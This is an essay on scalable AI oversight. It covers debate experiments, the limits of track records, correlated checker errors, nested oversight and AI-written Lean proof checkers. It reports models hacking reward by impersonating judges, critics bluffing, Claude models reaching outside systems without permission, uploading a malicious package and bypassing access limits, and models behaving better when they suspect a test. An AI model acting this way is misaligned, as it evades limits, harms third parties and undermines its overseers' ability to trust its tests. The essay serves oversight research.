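Earlier successes came mostly from an easier task. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes experiments with short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The debaters had read the story and could show verified quotations to the judge, who had not read it. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges in this setting were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found the same with language models as debaters. They also found that judges answered more accurately when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurately when consultants were, because judges agreed with persuasive consultants more often whether or not the consultants were right.

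Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which the judge could see all the information. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank, and judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone.

A quotation from a story can settle a question for a judge who hasn't read it, because she is able to understand the story. A judge who can't follow an AI system's reasoning may have access to all of it and still not understand it. If an AI system wrote the first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, she could open every file, but quoting a few lines to her would not help much.

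### When a critic helps a weaker model

Elasky and colleagues studied this harder case with programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model, acting as critic, accepted or disputed it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. Neither copy had to defend a view it judged false. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

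Debate helped in three of the five pairings of a strong model with a weaker one, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. There, the critic was better at recognising right solutions than the judge working alone, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither was true in the other two pairings. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B, the judge in one of those two, worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31% and mostly summarised what the critic had said.

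Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first comment, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. In theory, narrowing a dispute down to a small step should help, but these results show no sign of that, possibly because the problems were too short to need it.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later version of the work, added mathematics and reported gains over consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subject, with plain accuracy rising by 2.5 to 11 percentage points. One of the five is a doubtful success for debate. On a scale from 0 to 1, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 on mathematics with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it read only the solution, so debate only avoided the harm that consultancy did.

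The researchers now suspect that judges are mostly "rubber stamping" the critic. In one successful pairing, the judge was right 88% of the time when the critic was right and 47% of the time when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems. Copying a better critic makes a judge more accurate, but the judge's approval then gives people no new reason to trust the critic.

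### Letting the advisers agree

Jiang and colleagues tested disagreement resolution, their alternative to debate, on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions. Two AI advisers had disagreed on each question, and exactly one was right. Under this method, the advisers may change their answers.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Weak judge after a debate | 49.2% |
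| Weak judge after reading each adviser's separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Weak judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger adviser's answer | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, eight of them statistically significant. But judges who saw a debate did no better than the 50% they would have scored by picking between the two advisers' answers at random. They even did better when the advisers never replied to each other.

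The last row is the more serious challenge to disagreement resolution. A judge may not know which adviser is stronger, but a developer could often find out from earlier results. The method also depends almost entirely on the advisers, because when they ended up agreeing, which they did at least 96% of the time, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases.

Disagreement resolution also did less well with stronger judges. For one pair of advisers, the weakest judges scored an average of 6.3 points higher with it than with debate, while stronger judges scored about three points lower. Jiang and colleagues think stronger judges can learn something from watching the advisers argue.

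### Training models to debate

None of these experiments trained the models to win debates, although Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method. Training could make debaters better at exposing mistakes, but it could also teach them to exploit the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early success with such training, again using stories that the judge could not see.

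In 2026 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge's approval determined the reward, and the researchers used the known answers only for measurement. They report the results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how it is awarded, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

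Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge approved more and more of its solutions. The model had learned to impersonate the judge or a critic in remarks it inserted into its solutions, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic trained alongside it, the model reached 74.7% accuracy and stayed near that level. Training directly on the right answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability probably matters more than the extra two points, because on a task with no answer key, developers could not see when accuracy peaked and would not know when to stop training.

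The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it learned to write very long criticisms and won almost every debate. The researchers fixed this by limiting it to 150 words, though such a limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. They think debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

With a weaker judge, the critic won by bluffing, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the other side reply made the judge more accurate, although its replies used capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

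The paper contrasts these findings with a similar study from the same year by Wells and colleagues. Their model also got better at mathematics, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge became easier to exploit as training went on. A model can improve under a failing judge as long as right answers receive more reward on average than wrong ones. For example, a judge that rejects 70% of right solutions and 90% of wrong ones still accepts right solutions three times as often.

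The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest, since critics in both exploited the judge when they were free to. Kenton and colleagues attribute some of the difference in results to the problems each study used. The model in the other study could already solve most of its problems, so the researchers had to limit how long it could reason. The word limit on critics may explain much of the remaining difference, but nobody has run the two setups side by side.

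Another Google DeepMind experiment bears on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. The researchers trained a critic with the right answers available. It learned to recognise wrong solutions, but when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They think the judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from them.

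### How far the designs resemble the real problem

In many of these experiments, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%. Real AI systems usually answer correctly, so always accepting their answers is a much harder strategy to beat.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used this more realistic comparison in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, told them the model was usually right, and let them talk to it. Half the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people who checked GPT-4's answers online became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

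The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the chatbot for longer were less likely to be right. This suggests that people did well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. Recchia and colleagues point out that this advantage shrinks as models become able to answer the questions that people can.

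To score the judges, experimenters also need to know the right answers. They often use a design called "sandwiching", in which human experts supply the correct answers and the judge knows less than the AI system. No such experts exist for a system beyond human comprehension.

The gap between judge and debater has also been modest. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their stronger AI judges were close in ability to the debaters. Their human judges knew much less than Claude Opus 4.5, but they mostly lacked facts that anyone can understand, such as that Concorde carried passengers. The debaters also defended fixed claims and could not search for the falsehoods that these judges were most likely to believe. In a study of four oversight games by Joshua Engels and colleagues, cited by Elasky and colleagues, success rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger relative to its overseer.

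Formal mathematics offers a way to test judges on claims that nobody understands. Once someone proves the Riemann hypothesis, researchers could take from the proof a few thousand lemmas that even specialists find hard to assess, and replace half of them with altered versions that they can prove false in Lean. They would then know the right answers without anyone having to understand the reasons.

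Two strong models, trained to win, would debate each mathematical statement in ordinary language. The judges would be mathematicians from other fields, who would not be allowed to use Lean. A comparison group would see only one model's answer and how often that model is right. If the debate judges were no more accurate than this group, the debates would have added nothing to deferring to the model. Repeating the experiment with the same kind of judges and each new generation of models as debaters would show whether any benefit lasts as the gap in ability between models and judges grows.

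Such a test would have to be large, because detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65% takes nearly 1,500 judgements per group, about 16 times as many as in the main debate experiment by Carro and colleagues. It would also cover only statements that are definitely true or false, which excludes research plans and bus networks.

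## Does past reliability predict reliability on harder tasks?

A judge who can't tell which of two debaters is right can still check how often each has been right before. Such a track record is a good enough guide in breast cancer screening, where the next scan is much like the previous hundred thousand. It is less clear how much to rely on one when a task is harder than anything the system has done, or when a single failure would be a disaster.

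### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a system has completed n tasks without a failure, and each task had the same unknown probability p of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

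p ≈ 3/n.

If a system has given n answers with no failures, its record supports a failure rate below 3/n at 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table assumes that a specialist takes an hour to mark each answer and works 2,000 hours a year.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time for one specialist to mark them |
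|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 months |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 18 months |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 years |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,500 years |

One failure along the way raises the last requirement from 3 million trials to about 4.7 million.

A clean record is a weaker guide to the future than it may seem. Someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n trials without a failure, she should put the chance of another n clean trials at (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is only about one half for large n. She can be more confident if she had good reasons, independent of the record, to expect a low failure rate.

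### What testing cannot establish

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a program that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the program meets the requirement would take about 30 billion hours of running time without a failure.

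Butler and Finelli examined whether programmers could save time by measuring how quickly a program improves as they remove bugs, then extrapolating. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. They would also have to assume that a trend fitted to six repairs held for the next 17.

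Tests can run much faster than real use. If a program receives only one input a day but can process each in a tenth of a second, engineers could test it to the same standard in about 16 months. But a person or program also has to check each answer, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes much longer than producing it.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, reached similar conclusions in a 1993 paper. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they agree that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the testing equipment can be trusted, including the "test oracle", which decides whether an output is correct. They also reject the common belief that they had set a fixed limit on the reliability that can be claimed, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. How strong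 a claim people can support, and with how much confidence, depends on the system and on the evidence they have the resources to collect.

A popular chatbot may answer three million questions in a day, but few of those answers are reliably checked. Unchecked answers add nothing to its track record except the absence of complaints.

### Go programs that lost to weak players

The rule of three assumes that future tasks come from the same mix as past ones. The board game Go is a well-studied example of what can happen when they don't. Players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. ELF OpenGo, an early superhuman program, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and a later program, KataGo, was even stronger.

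In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. This adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit that one opponent rather than to play Go well. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat the adversary. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo then left open to capture. Even when KataGo searched about 10 million positions before each move, the adversary won 72% of the time.

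People could copy the trick without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, used it to beat a top program in 14 of 15 games on a public server, according to the project's page *Human games*.

Later attempts to fix the weakness were only partly successful. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

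- **Training on examples of the attack.** KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary. After further training, which took 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, the adversary won 92% of its games again.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final version of KataGo beat nearly all the attacks it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of that version's computing power, won 81% of games against it.
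- **A different type of neural network.** The new program reached professional strength but lost to the same kind of attack.

KataGo's defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of research on these attacks, reports that one new adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 version in 65% of games, but in only 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions. Another adversary then won 56% of games against a stronger version from May 2024 that also used the larger search.

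ELF OpenGo's 20 wins support a loss rate below about 14% against professionals like those four, but they put no limit on how often it would lose to someone who plays unlike any professional. Testing it against stronger professionals would not have helped, because the attack did not depend on skill. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach novices to defend against it. A system can therefore succeed on tasks that people find very hard and fail on ones they find easy, so it is risky to infer from success at one level of human difficulty that the system is safe at every lower level.

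Most users are not trying to make a system fail, and the attackers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked. KataGo's record in ordinary games was a good guide to further ordinary games. These points matter less when somebody gains from a failure. For example, some people will keep changing and resubmitting a false claim until an insurer's claims system approves it. The same can happen with an AI judge when another model is being trained to win its approval.

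### Records built on tasks that people can score

Harder tasks change the mix of cases a system faces, even when nobody is attacking it. They are also the tasks where people are least able to tell whether the system has failed.

The rule of three can take account of missed failures. If people notice only a fraction d of them, the chance that any one trial produces a visible failure is p × d. A record of n apparently clean trials then supports only

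p < 3/(d × n).

Suppose specialists check a model's answers to 3,000 short legal questions and find no mistakes. If they notice 90% of the mistakes on such questions, the record supports a failure rate below 1 in 900. Suppose they also find no serious mistakes in 3,000 long research plans, but notice only 1% of the serious mistakes in such plans. That record supports only a failure rate below 1 in 10. If they notice none, the record will be clean however many serious mistakes the plans contain.

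Developers can extrapolate from tasks they can score. If a model is right on 99% of tasks that take a person an hour, 98% of those that take a day and 97% of those that take a week, they might expect about 96% on tasks that take a month. They can partly test this method by predicting the week-long results from the shorter tasks alone, then comparing the prediction with the actual results. An accurate prediction would be some evidence that difficulty rises smoothly for the model as well as for people, but it would not rule out a sudden drop on month-long tasks, for instance because the model loses track of a decision it made in the second week.

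The hard tasks that people can score are a biased sample of all hard tasks. A formal proof can be extremely hard to find, but a proof checker can still determine whether it is valid. A model's record on difficult work will therefore contain a lot of mathematics and code, and little on problems like how to reform a school system. Success in mathematics and code may reflect general ability that also helps with those problems, but the record doesn't show how much of that ability carries over.

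Even failures that people would recognise at once can stay out of a record if nobody looks in the right place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed some relevant transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in August 2026, seven months after it happened. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and this process found the same four incidents but no others that were as serious.

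The wider search is much better evidence than the first. But Claude did the reviewing, so the result depends on Claude recognising misbehaviour by Claude models, and people would have to measure the fraction d for that task too.

### Systems that behave differently in tests

Unlike a thermometer, a language model may act differently when it picks up signs in its instructions that a task is a test.

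Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned explicitly about whether it was being tested. Upstox, an Indian brokerage that also publishes news, reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had found a "moderate effect" on the model's behaviour when it suspected a test. The model generally followed safety expectations more closely in those cases, so its test results would make it look somewhat safer than it was. Anthropic thought it could still detect important problems because it had improved its tests and also studied the model's internal workings and its behaviour in pilot deployments.

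The bias can also run the other way, because a model may act more recklessly if it believes nothing real is at stake. In the four hacking incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In the most worrying case, according to SecurityWeek, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside parties installed it.

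Anthropic later put two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, into a simulated copy of that situation. They took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so the experiment can't show whether they would have held back in a real system, and Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to real use. The original incident also shows why a model's belief that it is in a simulation is a poor safeguard.

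Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves perfectly when it does. If it passes three million tests without a failure, only the 30,000 it mistook for real work are evidence about how it does real work. By the rule of three, those 30,000 support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, rather than the 1 in a million that all three million would support if they counted. In practice, nobody knows exactly what percentage of tests a model recognises, because it may recognise a test without writing that it has.

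Using such a record therefore requires a prior judgement about the system. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it believes the model isn't capable enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. That may well be correct, but good behaviour in tests can't be the main support for it, because a model capable enough at deception would behave well in them too. Developers need other kinds of evidence, such as studies of the model's internal computation or records of its behaviour in ordinary work.

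### What real use revealed in October 2026

Ordinary work also shows what models do in situations that no tester thought of. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

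Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the hacking incidents. They still count as failures, because Claude worked around limits instead of stopping or asking. A user who knew only that Claude usually completed its tasks would have had no reason to expect this. If she had scored only whether Claude obtained the data, she might have counted some of these actions as successes.

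Behaviour like this can be rare enough to escape tests and still happen many times over a large number of tasks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a second-hand summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around restrictions in less than 0.01% of outputs. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a test of 1,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of finding no cases, while a million tasks would produce about 100.

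*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects the owners of real websites, but it also makes the tests less like real use, so a clean record from them will be weaker evidence about what Claude does on the live web.

### How a reliabilist can reply

None of this refutes the view that a record can justify trust. Durán already ties claims of reliability to context, and a reliabilist can narrow them further, for example from "this model is reliable" to "this version, with these tools, makes a serious mistake in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tenancy questions of the kind our advice centre receives, when nobody is trying to mislead it." Three thousand accurately marked answers without a serious mistake would support that narrower claim at 95% confidence.

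The model version behind a record matters because developers replace models often. Anthropic says that behaviour like that in the hacking incidents has shifted considerably in the models trained since. If so, the older models' failures and successes are both poor guides to how the newer ones will behave. A developer can carry over part of a record by running both versions on the same tasks, but this only reveals differences on those tasks.

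Continued monitoring can show when a narrow claim stops being true. Suppose the advice centre's model begins to make a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 answers after an update. If specialists check a random 1% of answers and recognise every mistake, they need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. By then the model will have given 300,000 answers, about 300 of them seriously wrong. The centre might accept this if it can contact the clients and correct the advice, but the operators of a dam could not.

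The most promising way to extend a model's record to harder tasks is to ask it for forecasts that events will later confirm or refute. For example, officials who can't judge a model's plan for a bus network can ask the model for the probability that each route will carry more than a certain number of passengers within six months. They can then check whether the forecasts came true without following the reasoning behind them. The model also can't behave better on tests than in real use, because every forecast is part of the real job.

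The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a lower average is better. Always answering 50% gives 0.25. By the usual statistical standards, fewer than 100 independent forecasts are enough to distinguish a model whose 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time from one whose 90% forecasts come true 80% of the time. But forecasts about bus routes in the same city are not independent, because one jump in fuel prices could make them all wrong.

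A model that forecasts well six months ahead may not forecast well 20 years ahead, and one that predicts passenger numbers well may be bad at designing routes. A few hundred forecasts are also far too few to test a claim about a one-in-a-million disaster. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that when people can't show that a system meets a very strict safety requirement, they can either decide not to use it or openly accept a less strict requirement, at least early in its working life. They regard this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which people can't make on technical evidence alone.

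The council could reasonably act on the model's passenger forecasts for the bus network once several hundred had come true about as often as the model predicted. It could use them to try the new timetable on a few routes, where a mistake would cause some months of inconvenience. The same record would not justify selling the old depots based on the model's prediction that the city will never need them again.

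## Are AI checkers independent enough to check one another?

If a council has to judge an AI system's plan for new bus routes before seeing whether they work, it could ask a second system to look for faults in the plan and a third to check the second. The extra checks help less if the systems tend to miss the same faults.

### What correlated errors cost

Suppose that two checkers each miss 5% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same error 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. More generally, if each misses a proportion p of errors and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the proportion that both miss is

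p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

If two checkers each miss 5% of errors and the correlation between their misses is ρ = 0.3, the share of errors that gets past both is 0.0025 + 0.01425, or about 1.7%. That is nearly seven times the 0.25% that would get past both if the checkers were independent. When the first checker misses an error, the second has about a one in three chance of missing it too.

A second checker's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value. One that misses 20% of errors, but independently of the first checker, would reduce the share of errors that both miss to 1%. It would be more useful than the correlated checker that misses only 5%.

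Adding more checkers of the same kind may hardly help. For example, a correlation of 0.3 between checkers' misses could arise because all of them miss the same 1.6% or so of errors and each independently misses 3.5% of the rest. Ten such checkers together would still miss about 1.6% of errors, whereas ten fully independent checkers with the same individual miss rate, about 5%, would together miss about one in ten trillion.

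People can measure how correlated two checkers' misses are by planting errors. If each checker misses 50 of 1,000 planted errors, both should miss the same two or three if their misses are independent, and about 17 if the correlation is 0.3. But the result may not hold for kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

Independence also may not be enough if someone is trying to get an error through. Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture passed two Lean checkers by exploiting an unrelated bug in each. Two independent checkers are unlikely to both miss an accidental error, but they offer much less protection against a prover that can search for an error they both miss.

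### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. Accurate models agree on most questions because they are both right, so for multiple-choice questions the researchers looked only at cases where both models were wrong. On one leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer in 60% of these cases. On a question with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

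The correlation was substantially higher between individually accurate models, and between models that shared a developer or base architecture. Other measures, such as overall agreement, gave similar results.

The 60% figure can't be used as ρ in the formula above, because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question. A checker that reaches a different wrong answer may still notice an error, while one that reaches the same wrong answer will probably confirm it.

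The paper mentions a less worrying explanation for some of the agreement: certain wrong answers are closer to the right one, so better models prefer them. Faulty answer keys could have a similar effect. If the key is wrong, two models that both find the right answer are counted as making the same mistake, and this will happen most often with accurate models. Physicists who re-examined 152 apparent errors on three public physics benchmarks attributed only four to the model. Some of the errors that strong models appear to share may therefore be correct answers.

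*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how similarity between language models affects the marks that several of them gave to other models' answers. One judge, Google's Gemma 2 27B, marked about 8,700 answers from each of 38 other models, which ranged in size from 135 million to 72 billion parameters. Judges tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. One would expect this if judges can't detect mistakes they would have made themselves.

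The paper also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. In another experiment, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two knew different things, so a weaker model can help a stronger one if it knows things the stronger one doesn't.

Both studies used models from early 2025 or earlier, so their figures don't describe the systems of late 2026. If the trend has continued, a council that uses two leading models from different companies gets less than two independent checks.

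### Overseeing a stronger system

A checker also has to be able to find the errors. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) studies how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees. It treats oversight as a game and gives both players Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points in eleven games.

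A model's rating at a particular oversight game need not rise steadily with its general ability. In the curves that Engels and colleagues fitted, it stays flat while a model is too weak to play sensibly, then climbs, then levels off once the model has mastered the task. After trying the approach on a version of the game Nim, they applied it to four others:

- debate;
- Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy;
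- Backdoor Code, in which the overseer looks for malicious code;
- Wargames, a simulated conflict.

They then considered "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to check the next. For a final system 400 points above the first trusted one in general ability, they estimated success rates of 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates were lower for stronger systems.

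A simplified example shows why the number of steps matters. Under the Elo formula, the overseer wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^(d/400)),

where d is the number of points by which the other system is ahead. Suppose the final system is 800 points stronger than the first trusted one, but the rules of the game give the overseer an advantage worth 400 points at every step. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the results are as follows.

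| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 points | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 points | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 points | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 points | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are easier, but each one can fail, so beyond a certain number, adding steps lowers the overall chance of success. If the rules give the overseer no advantage, splitting the capability gap into steps only lowers that chance. The induction therefore works only on tasks where checking is easier than deceiving, however many intermediate systems it uses.

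The two sets of findings are in tension, because an overseer does best when it is close in ability to the system it oversees, but two able systems are also more likely to share mistakes. The overlap in mistakes will probably be greatest if one developer builds the whole chain of models, deriving each from the last.

### Who wrote the checkers of the Riemann proof?

The programs that checked Alpöge's proof are the best-grounded chain of AI-written checks so far. De Moura confirms that Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, and says the models Fable and Opus did the work under "heavy supervision" by Breitner. He doesn't name the AI system that translated con-leche into the programming language Rust to make con-ron.

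| Checker | Who wrote it | Language | What it shares with another checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's developers | C++ | Some of its design is copied in lean4lean |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey | Rust | Only the rules of Lean's logic, as far as is known |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro | Lean | Part of the official kernel's design |
| con-leche | Claude, supervised by Breitner | Lean | Lean's compiler and runtime, with lean4lean |
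| con-ron | An AI system, directed by Breitner | Rust | con-leche's method of checking |

These programs show how checkers with a common origin can share errors. In July, Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because, as de Moura explains, its code for the relevant feature was ported from the kernel's. Nanoda, which Bailey wrote separately, did not have the bug. Porting a checker to another language doesn't remove failures that come from its design.

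The Lean Kernel Arena, a public set of tests for Lean checkers, shows something similar for con-leche and con-ron. Both score 94 out of 97, 144 out of 150 and 30 out of 30 in its three groups of tests, while nanoda scores 97, 148 and 28. A checker can lose marks by declining to give a verdict, so a lower score doesn't mean that it accepted a false proof. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Arena, but names such as "sokonanoda" and "nanobruijn" suggest that several descend from nanoda, so far fewer than 36 may be independent.

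Huxiu's *Lean社区通过“形式化验证”* (2026) points out that Claude also had a part in several stages of the Riemann proof. Claude proposed a central step of the argument and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Claude fails to recognize some kind of invalid inference, that failure could have affected both the proof and the program that checked it. Nanoda's verdict helps address this worry because Claude did not write nanoda. The consistency proof also helps, because its validity does not depend on who wrote it.

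### What the consistency proof establishes

Con-leche has a proof that every collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in set theory. A model assigns a set to each Lean expression so that a proof of a theorem is a member of the theorem's set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so nothing that con-leche accepts can contain a proof of a contradiction.

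The proof assumes the consistency of a set theory stronger than the one most mathematicians learn. Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory is consistent with infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals" added. These are infinite sizes so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach them. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) establishes the stronger result that the two systems prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, the language that deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Someone who accepts the stronger set theory therefore has no further reason to doubt what Lean's logic proves about whole numbers.

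A logic can be consistent, meaning free of contradictions, and still prove some false statements. But if Lean's logic is consistent and proves the Riemann hypothesis, the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be for every whole number above 5,040. If the hypothesis were false, some number would break that limit, and a long enough calculation would show that it did. Lean's logic could carry out that calculation, so it would both prove and disprove the hypothesis, which is a contradiction.

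Breitner first tried to build a checker that would have required less trust. In late July he had Claude modify nanoda so that it justified each of its steps in a small, simple system of set theory. This would have shown little about the program's reliability in general, but each proof it accepted would have come with its own justification. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow and he gave it up. Con-leche needs only one proof, which covers every file it will ever check. It is also fast, executing about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on the whole of Mathlib, according to de Moura.

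### What people still have to trust

Con-leche's users rely on set theory and on the official kernel, which checked the consistency proof. As with any specification, someone also has to read the formal definition of "consistent".

The compiler and the runtime matter too. The runtime is the code that handles memory, files and large numbers while a Lean program runs. The proof assumes that the runtime works correctly, but it doesn't always. Kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes a fault present in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. When a program tried to read the largest number of bytes the computer could represent, the runtime set aside room for only 23 bytes, so the data could spill into other memory. A specially made 156-byte file could trigger the fault.

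Con-ron is meant to protect against bugs in Lean's compiler and runtime. It runs on Rust's, which are very unlikely to have the same bug. Breitner used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's method. Con-ron adds almost no protection against a flaw in the method itself, but the consistency proof already covers that.

Lean4lean should eventually provide a third verified kernel. Carneiro reports in *Lean4Lean* that it runs 20–50% slower than the official kernel and that he is working towards a proof of its correctness. In October, de Moura expected this proof within a few months. Because lean4lean follows the official kernel closely, trying to complete the proof would also reveal design faults that the two share, as it would have revealed the July bug.

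### AI systems that look for bugs in proof checkers

Proof checkers faced more determined attacks in 2026 than ever before, because AI systems had become good at finding bugs. On 22 July, three days before Kumar's "disproof" appeared, Lean's developers fixed another fault in the kernel, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that a malicious program could have used the fault to get any theorem accepted, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. People who followed the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs were safe.

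Selsam's AI search at OpenAI then found the further kernel bugs that nanoda caught. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) described a bug that Ilunga and colleagues at the security firm Trail of Bits had found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean mishandled requests for text at an extremely distant position. The team used the bug to produce a tiny, meaningless "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean's display marked as correct.

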